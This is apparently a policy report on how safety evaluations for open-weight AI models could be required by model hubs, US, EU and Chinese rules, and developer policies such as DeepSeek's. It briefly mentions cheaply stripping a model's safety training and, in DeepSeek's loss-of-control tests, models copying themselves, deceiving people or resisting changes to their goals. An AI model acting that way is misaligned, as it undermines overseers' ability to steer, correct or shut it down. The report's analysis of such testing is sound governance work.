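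A voluntary system may come sooner. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that in August a coalition of more than 120 organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), whose members would have to disclose certain failures of AI agents and keep detailed records of them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* adds that members would confidentially share what they learned, including from near misses. It names Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat among the drafters. None of these five is a leading developer of closed models. SAFE would have helped in July only if OpenAI had belonged to it and had noticed the breach.

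### Requiring a safety evaluation

Chen and Mojica-Hanke and their colleagues want hubs to demand better records. A stronger proposal is for hubs to refuse to publish any model above a certain size or capability without a safety evaluation. Hubs would use their control over distribution much as browser makers do with the companies that issue website certificates. For an original model, the evaluation would have to cover both ordinary use and determined efforts to modify the model. The maker of a derivative would name the base model and repeat the tests whose results the changes might have affected.

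Cost is a serious objection to testing every model. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 27,311 new models a week on Hugging Face in 2025. A hobbyist who compresses a model to run on a laptop cannot pay for a month of expert work. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (2024) warns that fuller evaluations could burden small communities, which are often informal and may struggle to agree on what to test.

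Downloads were heavily concentrated in models that others had built on, which made up less than 3% of those on the site but received 82% of downloads. Models near the frontier are rarer still. The 37 model families in RAND's review were released at a rate of about two a month. Most came from organisations that had already paid to train a large model, so an evaluation would add fairly little to their costs.

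The threshold is harder to set. A hub can measure a model's size, but it cannot know the model's capability before somebody tests it. Size is a reasonable first filter for hacking or biological risks, although the limit would have to fall over time as smaller models improve. A size limit would be useless against the harm in the Civitai case, where the models were small add-ons. A hub could instead require tests once a model reached a set number of downloads. By then thousands of people might have copies, so this rule would suit problems that a later warning can fix, but not the most dangerous abilities.

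Developers could also move their models elsewhere. The Civitai users could rely on hidden copies because they only wanted to preserve the models and share them among themselves. A company that wants programmers to build on its model needs people to find it, so it would lose much more by leaving Hugging Face. This gives the hub some power over commercial developers, but the least over the most famous ones. DeepSeek could put its weights on its own site or on ModelScope, and many users would follow. If only one hub required tests, its competitors would gain models and visitors, so each hub has a reason to wait for the others.

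Peer-to-peer sharing avoids hubs. Users send pieces of a file to one another, so no central site can refuse to publish it. Meta could not even remove unofficial copies of Llama from ordinary websites. A model larger than a terabyte is awkward to share this way, but the well-funded groups that could run it could also manage to download it. A hub requirement would therefore do little to keep a model from a capable attacker once someone had released the weights. It could still make developers test models before release, and some might find a reason not to release them.

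Hugging Face may also lack the expertise to judge the results. Even for malicious code, a relatively well-understood problem, the company relies on a specialist to do the scanning, and researchers do not yet agree on how to test whether a modified model is dangerous. If the hub ran the tests itself, it would be more exposed to attack. The July breach began with a malicious dataset that ran code on Hugging Face's systems, and running every large upload would give attackers more opportunities to do something similar.

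The hub could leave the testing to outside evaluators and check only that a report from one of them matched the uploaded file. It can do this easily because it holds the file and can compute its hash. This would stop a developer from attaching a good report to a different version of the model, as Heron Clinic's makers did when they copied Heron's card. Hugging Face would still need enough staff to enforce the rule, and the openly pornographic models that Transformer found suggest that it does not always enforce its existing rules.

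Neutrality is a greater problem if the hub also decides which results are good enough. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, and it publishes some of its own. Its policy page lists dozens of submissions to governments, including comments on successive drafts of the EU's code for general-purpose models, so it would be applying rules it had lobbied over. Its takedowns have not always looked even-handed. In 2023 it removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. One case is weak evidence of political bias, but a developer whose model failed would cite it.

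ModelScope has a more direct conflict of interest, since Alibaba would decide whether DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai could publish models that compete with Qwen. Both hubs would be easier to trust if someone else chose the evaluators and set the pass mark. Hugging Face and ModelScope could then apply the same rule, if each accepted reports from evaluators in the other's country.

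## Public authorities and standards bodies

If hubs began to require safety tests, someone would still have to choose the evaluators and set the pass mark. Governments are the obvious candidates because they can compel developers, while a hub can only refuse to host a model. But no government has authority over every leading developer, and different governments' rules cover different models. Several governments decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations.

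| Rule | What it covers | Open weights | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework, August 2026 | Leading closed models that pose national security risks | Excluded | Test a model before release, if the developer agrees |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers that earn over $500 million a year | Included | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
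| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Included, with some exemptions below 10²⁵ | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or order it to withdraw a model |
| China's draft export rules, October 2026 | Chinese models above 10²⁶ operations or two trillion parameters, or in the world's top ten | Included until they are public | Require a licence, or forbid the export |

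*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October 2026. A model trained with that much compute is above the European threshold but well below the Californian one, so its developer has to run a safety evaluation for the EU but not for California.

### The American framework

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise any mandatory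 licence or approval.

The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones. Before release, only the developer has the weights of an open-weight model, as with a closed one, so the government could test it in the same 30 days. This testing would arguably matter more than testing a closed model, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

The framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August excluded open models. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and it doesn't clearly define either criterion. Another clause says that nothing in the framework should restrict open models once developers have released them. That clause alone would still have allowed tests before release, so excluding open models went further than protecting people who already use them.

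The White House has not published the framework or a detailed reason for excluding open models. One possible reason is that they are less capable. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that they do not yet match the top American models. But the gap is a few months, so open models would soon catch up on any particular ability, and the reason would no longer apply to it. Officials seem to know this, since *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that they told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) also mentions that a leap in ability could bring an open model under review.

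Another explanation is that a voluntary scheme could never have covered the strongest open models, which are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, says in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework was never the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. He is probably right, but this does not explain why the framework leaves out American open models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta and Nvidia both attended the August meeting. The government could have asked them to submit their open models.

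Politics may explain more of the exemption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Mitchell notes that Nvidia's chief executive had met Trump and two cabinet members the week before the meeting, though this doesn't show that Nvidia asked for the exemption. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thinks the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies, which the administration presumably doesn't want.

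Critics objected to the secrecy at least as much. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the test itself but none to hide how the programme works. Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from tuning their models to the test, but a foreign institute cannot apply a pass mark it has never seen, and an open-weight developer outside the scheme cannot choose to meet it. The framework would therefore be a poor basis for a shared standard even if it covered open models.

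The administration does not appear to have extended the framework by early December. It had, however, brought Nvidia and Meta, which both develop open models, into a separate pledge that they signed with four others in September. The pledge applies to companies regardless of how they release their models. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors. The signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

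Nvidia cannot monitor downloaded copies of its open-weight models, so part of the pledge is poorly suited to them. Each company also appears to set its own minimum standards. The pledge has no formal enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The US government has stronger tools. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until Anthropic had improved their security, Forlini reports. Axios reports that officials considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the hosts guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. They also considered the Entity List, which would cut off American access unless the government granted a licence. Such a liability rule would give hosts a strong reason to test open models and would not need a Chinese developer's cooperation.

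### Testing without the developer's permission

CAISI can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI shortly before the June order, and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It needs no agreement to test an open-weight model because it can download the weights. CAISI published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026).

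CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how one evaluator can test both open and commercial models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. To measure ability, it used versions of the leading American models with the host's safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. To measure safeguards, it used the public versions of the American models.

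GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked for a working attack on a software flaw without giving a reason. It answered requests for sensitive biological information more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI left every model's trained-in refusals in place, and says its results are therefore only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. The procedure covers both open and closed models, but it has no pass mark and lacks the worst-case test that open weights need.

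The report came out three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. CAISI and UK AISI were quicker with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have kept the weights private.

On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the best models did so on about 20. Moonshot then published the weights. Neither institute could have prevented this, and the results may not have seemed alarming enough to justify a delay. But when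 a developer launches a hosted model before releasing its weights, public testers have a chance to report their findings before the release, even without the developer's formal cooperation.

A Chinese developer has reasons to doubt that CAISI is a neutral judge. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek measured both how easily the models could be jailbroken and how often they repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives (NIST, 2025). CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that Artificial Analysis' index showed a fairly steady gap, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. Different test sets could explain the disagreement, and CAISI published enough of its method on GLM-5.2 for others to repeat much of it. Still, Chinese companies will find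 it hard to accept a test from a rival government's trade department as a condition of release.

Government purchasing could give such tests more force. NIST says CAISI has agreed to support evaluations for federal procurement. According to Uren, the House committees' November report goes further by proposing a national open-weight programme that would combine shared evaluation infrastructure with federal purchases. An agency can ask the same questions about every model it buys, open or closed, without a new law. This would influence only developers and hosts that want government customers, a group that excludes most Chinese companies.

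### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. A large developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and, when it releases a new frontier model, summaries of its risk assessments. The law doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. However, developers must explain in their frameworks how they take account of national and international standards, so if a shared standard appeared, covered companies would have to explain how they were responding to it.

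New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to resemble California's law and has similar thresholds. Both laws include open models in principle but would not currently cover the Chinese ones, since none is thought to have used 10²⁶ operations. Z.ai would also fall short on revenue, which CAISI puts at $105 million for 2025, about a fifth of the amount that makes a company a large developer in California. Higher thresholds spare small companies paperwork but exclude some of the world's most capable open-weight models.

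Congress may override these laws. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Closed developers must document how they trained and tested their models and give some of this information to companies that build on them. Open-source developers are exempt from both duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

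To qualify as open-source under the EU's AI Act, a model must have a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and its developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to ask for permission. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 would therefore not qualify, and Alibaba's licence for its flagship Qwen 3.8-Max probably would not either. The Act requires less information about training data than the Open Source Initiative does, so a model can be open-source under the Act without meeting the initiative's definition.

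The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model. Developers of these models, open or closed, must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not require developers of other models, open or closed, to test for dangerous abilities, so the exemption mostly deprives outsiders of information about whatever tests the developer chose to run.

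Someone who modifies a model can become its provider, the Act's term for the party with these duties. Under the guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff would be 10²⁵. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure and the model poses systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the cutoff.

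This rule works reasonably well for added ability, since large gains usually need a lot of further training, but badly for lost safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee estimated that reversing one Chinese model's safety training would cost a few thousand dollars, which buys a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to count as a provider. The people most likely to make a model dangerous on purpose therefore have no duty under these rules to test it, although other laws may punish what they do with it.

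Developers can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission. The first signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Mistral, IBM and the French company Pleias, which all publish weights. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code went beyond the Act. Both open and closed developers could evidently accept the same code, but no Chinese developer was among the first signatories, whether or not it published weights.

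The code is still not a shared safety standard, because it asks each signatory to define its own levels of risk and decide in advance which ones it will accept. It also lets a developer point to comparable models already on the market. Mistral signed the code, and a year later the Future of Life Institute's experts gave the company an F for risk assessment, so signing is weak evidence of how much testing a company has done.

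Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, though withdrawing an open-weight model would mostly stop new downloads from official sources. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

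The EU comes closest to having the legal power to require the same test for commercial and open-source models, but it has not yet chosen the test or the pass mark.

### China

China's National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says the new version updates the list of risks and adjusts the technical and governance measures for dealing with them. The measures are recommendations, as PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) notes, so the committee cannot punish companies for ignoring them. The 2025 version already warned that flaws in an open-source base model can spread to the models built on it.

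Some of the committee's other documents matter more, because companies follow them in the compulsory tests they submit to the cyberspace regulator. Those tests apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to publishing weights alone, so a company could have to test its chatbot at home but not the same model when it offers it to foreigners as a download. The government has also started to draft a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. In The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Brian Tse of Concordia AI calls it the first of its kind. If it applied to agents built on both open and closed models, it would be a binding common standard, though only within China.

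The draft export rules of 16 October deal with open weights more directly. They would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), which lists prohibited and restricted exports separately. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

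China's draft would put large models on the restricted list and require their developers to get a licence to export the weights. But the commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source development, and technology that is already public would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Hosted access for foreign customers would not count as an export. The American framework therefore covers closed models but not published weights, while the Chinese draft covers transfers of weights but not customers' use of a model through an app.

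The prohibition's effect depends on how broadly officials read it. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry's spokesperson justified it by pointing to AI that can write and modify malicious code by itself. If the prohibition covers only specialised attack tools, it will hardly affect general models, but if it covers any model with that ability, most of the strongest coding models might be barred from release. Officials would then need a test to identify those models, and it could become a safety threshold for releasing Chinese open-weight models. The restricted list has no such test. ChinaTalk notes that its top-ten criterion counts popularity and training efficiency as well as safety, so a model could need a licence because it is widely used.

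The exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to release models sooner. ChinaTalk points out that a company with a model over the threshold could avoid the rules by publishing it before they become final. A rushed release would leave less time for testing.

So far, several companies seem to have become more cautious instead. The Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson found in November that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. The draft was then a month old and had no legal force, although a temporary duty to register exports took effect the day the draft was published. The companies may have had other motives. CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Z.ai took precautions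 with GLM-5.3 in August, before the draft existed. But if the proposal contributed even partly, one government influenced several of the main open-weight developers without passing a law. That weakens the second step of the argument, since these few companies produce many of the strongest models that others adapt.

People outside China might not see the results of any tests. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases. A government could enforce a strict test but keep the results secret, leaving developers elsewhere unable to compare them with their own.

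### Bodies without legal force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has an advantage over every government because its members include the national standards bodies of both the United States and China. Its main AI standard so far, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. It applies equally to companies whether or not they publish model weights. But an auditor certifies the organisation's management, not its models, so a company could hold the certificate and still release a model without testing what happens when someone removes the safeguards. ISO standards also usually take years to write, while open models trail closed ones by months.

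The European committees CEN and CENELEC write technical standards, and companies that follow a standard accepted by the Commission are presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. The Commission first asked the committees for standards on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, and they missed the original 2025 deadline. For general-purpose models, companies can use the Code of Practice to show compliance until a standard exists. A European standard for testing those models could turn the code's broad duties into a specific procedure, and would apply to both open and closed models above the threshold.

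Membership of the Frontier Model Forum and China's AI Industry Alliance follows nationality much more closely than openness. The Forum is an industry group that develops safety practices, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities. By 2025 they were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta joined in 2024, when it was still publishing its best models, so openness did not keep it out. No Chinese company belonged, and neither did Mistral or Nvidia. In China, the institute CAICT runs safety evaluations with the Alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI.

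The same is true of the international network of AI institutes, which started in 2024 with ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, France, Japan and Singapore, but not China. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, in a first joint exercise to work out how several institutes could test one model together. Open weights suit this kind of work because every institute can run the same model. The joint report on Kimi K3 shows that two members can now publish a common result within a week of a launch. The network could probably agree on a method before any government did, but its members would have to persuade developers to use it.

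In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* describes it as an attempt to build an alternative to American-led AI governance, centred on developing countries. If the organisation and the network both wrote tests, the world could end up with two standards, each covering open and closed models.

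### One model in three countries

Suppose a company in Shenzhen uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a 1.5-trillion-parameter model called Plover, and publishes the weights on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 license in December 2026. An American cloud company hosts Plover for its customers. A company in Lyon uses another 10²³ operations to train it further to translate technical manuals, and sells the result in France.

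| Who might demand a test | From whom | Which test |
|---|---|---|
| China's cyberspace regulator | The Shenzhen company, if it offers Plover to the public in China | Mainly political and social content |
| China's commerce ministry | The Shenzhen company | None yet, though it may require registration |
| CAISI | Nobody | None, but it can test the download itself |
| California | Nobody, as Plover is below 10²⁶ operations | None |
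| European Commission | The Shenzhen company | Dangerous abilities, including adversarial tests |
| Customers | The American host and the Lyon company | Whatever the contract says |

In China, Plover is too small to meet two of the draft thresholds, but it could meet the third by placing in the top ten of some ranking. The Shenzhen company would then probably get an automatic licence. It may already have to register, because the form asks about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

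Neither the federal framework nor SB 53 requires the American host to run a safety test. CAISI might publish a report that worries the host's customers, who could then ask for filters or switch to another model. That pressure could come quickly, but it would affect the hosted service much more than the downloads.

The EU imposes the strictest requirement. Plover's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so the Shenzhen company loses the open-source exemption and must evaluate the model. If the company ignores the Commission and has no business in Europe, a fine will be hard to collect. The Lyon company's further training used only 0.5% of Plover's original computing power, far below the one-third threshold, so it does not make the company a provider. The Lyon company can sell its translator without testing Plover for hacking or biological risks.

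The outcome changes if the Shenzhen company uses a licence that clearly excludes the EU, as Tencent has done for some of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider. The Lyon company would then have to evaluate a model it may know little about, even though its product only translates manuals. It would probably switch to a model that the developer had already evaluated, and if enough European companies did the same, the Shenzhen company would have a commercial reason to test its own.

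None of these demands would apply to a hobbyist who removed Plover's refusals and uploaded the modified model. The change would take too little computing power for the hobbyist to count as a provider under European rules, and neither California's law nor the American framework would cover it. Hugging Face could still refuse to host the modified model.

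## Release decisions that depend on rivals' models

No law or hub covers every model, so some developers would have to follow a shared standard while their rivals ignored it. The third step of the argument is that these developers have less reason to follow the standard while capable models stay outside it. Several sets of rules, including the EU's Code of Practice and the policies of OpenAI and DeepSeek, already contain this reasoning, so one company's release can reduce what another has to do.

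### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is what a release adds to existing risk. Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a poison, and anyone can find the same explanation with a search engine. The explanation is dangerous, but the chatbot's marginal risk is close to zero.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues did much to establish the idea that the debate over open models should focus on the risk they add. Critics were then warning that such models would help people write phishing emails, spread disinformation and make biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues asked anyone making such a claim to name a specific threat, then assess how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences would work against it. The critic would also need to provide evidence that open models made the threat worse and estimate how easily the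 defences could adapt. Most of the studies they examined had covered only some of these steps.

In 2024, people assessing a model's risk mostly compared the model with the internet. Now they often compare it with other models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This baseline is much less stable because each stronger open release raises it, making the next model seem to add less risk. Ten releases could each have a low marginal risk but together make attacks much easier.

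Comparing a model with rivals' models also works better for judging the risk of misuse than the risk of accidents. A criminal will usually pick the most useful model available, so releasing a weaker one adds little risk. But each model in use adds its own chance of an accident. If an agent deletes a hospital's records by mistake, the harm to the hospital is the same whether or not a rival's agent makes that mistake more often.

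### Comparisons in existing rules

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice reduces a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment under the code. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks. The developer must also know the reference model's design and safeguards well, which usually means it built that model itself.

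*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large model and two smaller ones together. If the company can show that the large model is safe and gives the smaller ones similar safeguards, it has little left to do for the smaller ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, it may not have to publish summaries of its safety work on them either. This avoids repeated testing. A careless rival would seldom have much influence, since its model would rarely qualify as a reference.

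A rival can affect the code's security rule much more easily. Signatories must protect their models' weights from theft, unless a model is less capable than at least one that people can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it applies whether or not the downloadable model was safe to release. Open-weight models are three to seven months behind closed ones, so many closed models could qualify within a year of release.

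OpenAI's policy allows weaker safeguards as well as weaker security. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. For any such change, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to confirm that the rival has released the system, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

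The last condition is weak if the rival has hardly any safeguards. The condition on overall risk is stronger, but it relies on OpenAI to judge the marginal risk of its own product. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, under which the company would also have pressed the US government to regulate.

These clauses show that leading closed developers expected a rival's release to affect their own safeguards, but they are not evidence that this has happened. OpenAI would have to announce any such change, and it does not appear to have announced one.

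### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, the first from a Chinese company to deal specifically with open weights. In July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had reportedly told investors that DeepSeek would open even its strongest models, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой* (2026). Under the policy, DeepSeek will still generally release open weights but may withhold a model it considers too dangerous.

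DeepSeek first tests each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*). It includes models copying themselves, deceiving people or resisting changes to their goals.

In each area the testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people may have little tendency to do so. 刘 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes between this ability and tendency.

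The answer to the third question depends on how people will get the model, so DeepSeek assesses and approves hosted access and published weights separately. If it plans to publish the weights, it also tests the model without the filters that run on its own servers. Concordia AI's shutdown test a week earlier had shown how much difference those filters can make.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and places it in one of three tiers, L1 to L3. It does this separately for each area, regardless of overall rankings, so a model that is mediocre at most things could still be in the top tier for biology. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports that the comparison uses the same kinds of benchmark for each model.

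DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis for models at L2 and above. A red line is a level of risk that the company will not accept, whatever other models can do. DeepSeek assesses how much risk remains after safeguards and whether it is below that line. The company must keep an L3 model's weights private unless it has recorded a sufficient safety margin, but it may still be able to offer the model through its app.

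Testers also have to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and how uncertain those estimates are. According to the fullest account, 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), they must record the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The cumulative measure could reveal the risk from a series of releases that each looked harmless. *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities.

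DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve the publication of weights for any L2 or L3 model. The committee has at least seven members from teams including management, legal, product and model development. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. The company also separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them. These precautions are useful, but the people who make the final decision still work for a company that benefits from releasing models.

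Each new model card must say that DeepSeek completed the assessment, summarise the results and give the reasons for release. That would be a clear improvement on the system card for V3.2. However, DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models, according to ChinaTechNews, so outsiders may learn that a model passed but not by how much.

### A threshold that moves

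Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek has three candidate models that score 55, 70 and 85. These invented scores show how the tiers work, though DeepSeek's real classification relies on expert judgement as well as benchmarks.

| Candidate's score | Tier | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | L1, below the best open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
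| 70 | L2, between the best open and closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without guardrails, and committee approval; it must also consider a phased release |
| 85 | L3, above the best closed model | A recorded safety margin below the red line, and committee approval |

DeepSeek gets approval for the model that scores 70 and publishes its weights, so the best open-weight model now scores 70. A month later the company has a new candidate that scores 68 and falls into L1. Before the earlier release, the same model would have been in L2 and would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

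This is defensible for misuse, since an attacker who wants help with hacking can already download the better model. But the threshold would have moved in the same way if another company had released the model at 70 without testing it. DeepSeek's own model would need less scrutiny because a competitor had been careless. A single release could loosen the rule for every developer with a similar policy.

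The upper threshold moves too. If a closed developer launches a model that scores 90, DeepSeek's candidate at 85 drops from L3 to L2. This change is harder to defend because the best closed score, though a reasonable guide to what is technically possible, is a poor guide to what attackers already have. Attackers can use the closed model only under its host's safeguards, so DeepSeek's release might be the first to give them that ability without restrictions.

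Fixed red lines limit this effect. If DeepSeek's experts decided that a score above 75 meant unacceptable risk, the model at 85 would stay private even after its tier fell to L2, because L2 also requires a red-line analysis. DeepSeek could release a series of models at 65, 70 and 74, each only slightly better than the last, but the next one, at 80, would cross the red line.

The tiers alone would still allow DeepSeek to release some models above the red line without a red-line analysis. Suppose a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 78, and DeepSeek's next candidate scores 76. The candidate is above the red line but below the best open-weight model, so it falls into L1, which does not require the analysis. DeepSeek might stop the release anyway, because its general rule forbids any release with unacceptable remaining risk. The company could close the gap by requiring a red-line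 analysis for every open-weight release.

A red line also has to stay fixed. DeepSeek's red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). The policy refers to categories in a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the lines are not purely DeepSeek's invention. But experts may get used to abilities that once alarmed them, and Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the company will review the policy at least once a year. Without published limits, outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a sensible correction or part of a gradual weakening of the policy.

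### When testing pays

Whether a rival's release leads a developer to test less depends on what the developer gains and loses by testing. Suppose two companies, A and B, have equally capable models almost ready for release. Each can test its model thoroughly and accept any resulting delay or changes, or skip the test.

A company loses 3 points by testing. If both companies test, each gains 5 points, because fewer attacks mean fewer lawsuits and less risk of harsh new laws for the whole industry. If only one tests, attackers use the untested model and neither company gains the 5 points. The company that skipped the test also takes customers worth 1 point from the one that tested.

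| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 4, B gains 1 |
| A skips | A gains 1, B loses 4 | Neither gains or loses |

If A expects B to test, A does better by testing too, since it gains 2 points instead of 1. If A expects B to skip, A does better by skipping, since it would lose 4 points by testing alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies would prefer that everyone tested, but each will test only if it trusts the other to test. A shared standard could solve the problem without fines if each company could check the other's results in time.

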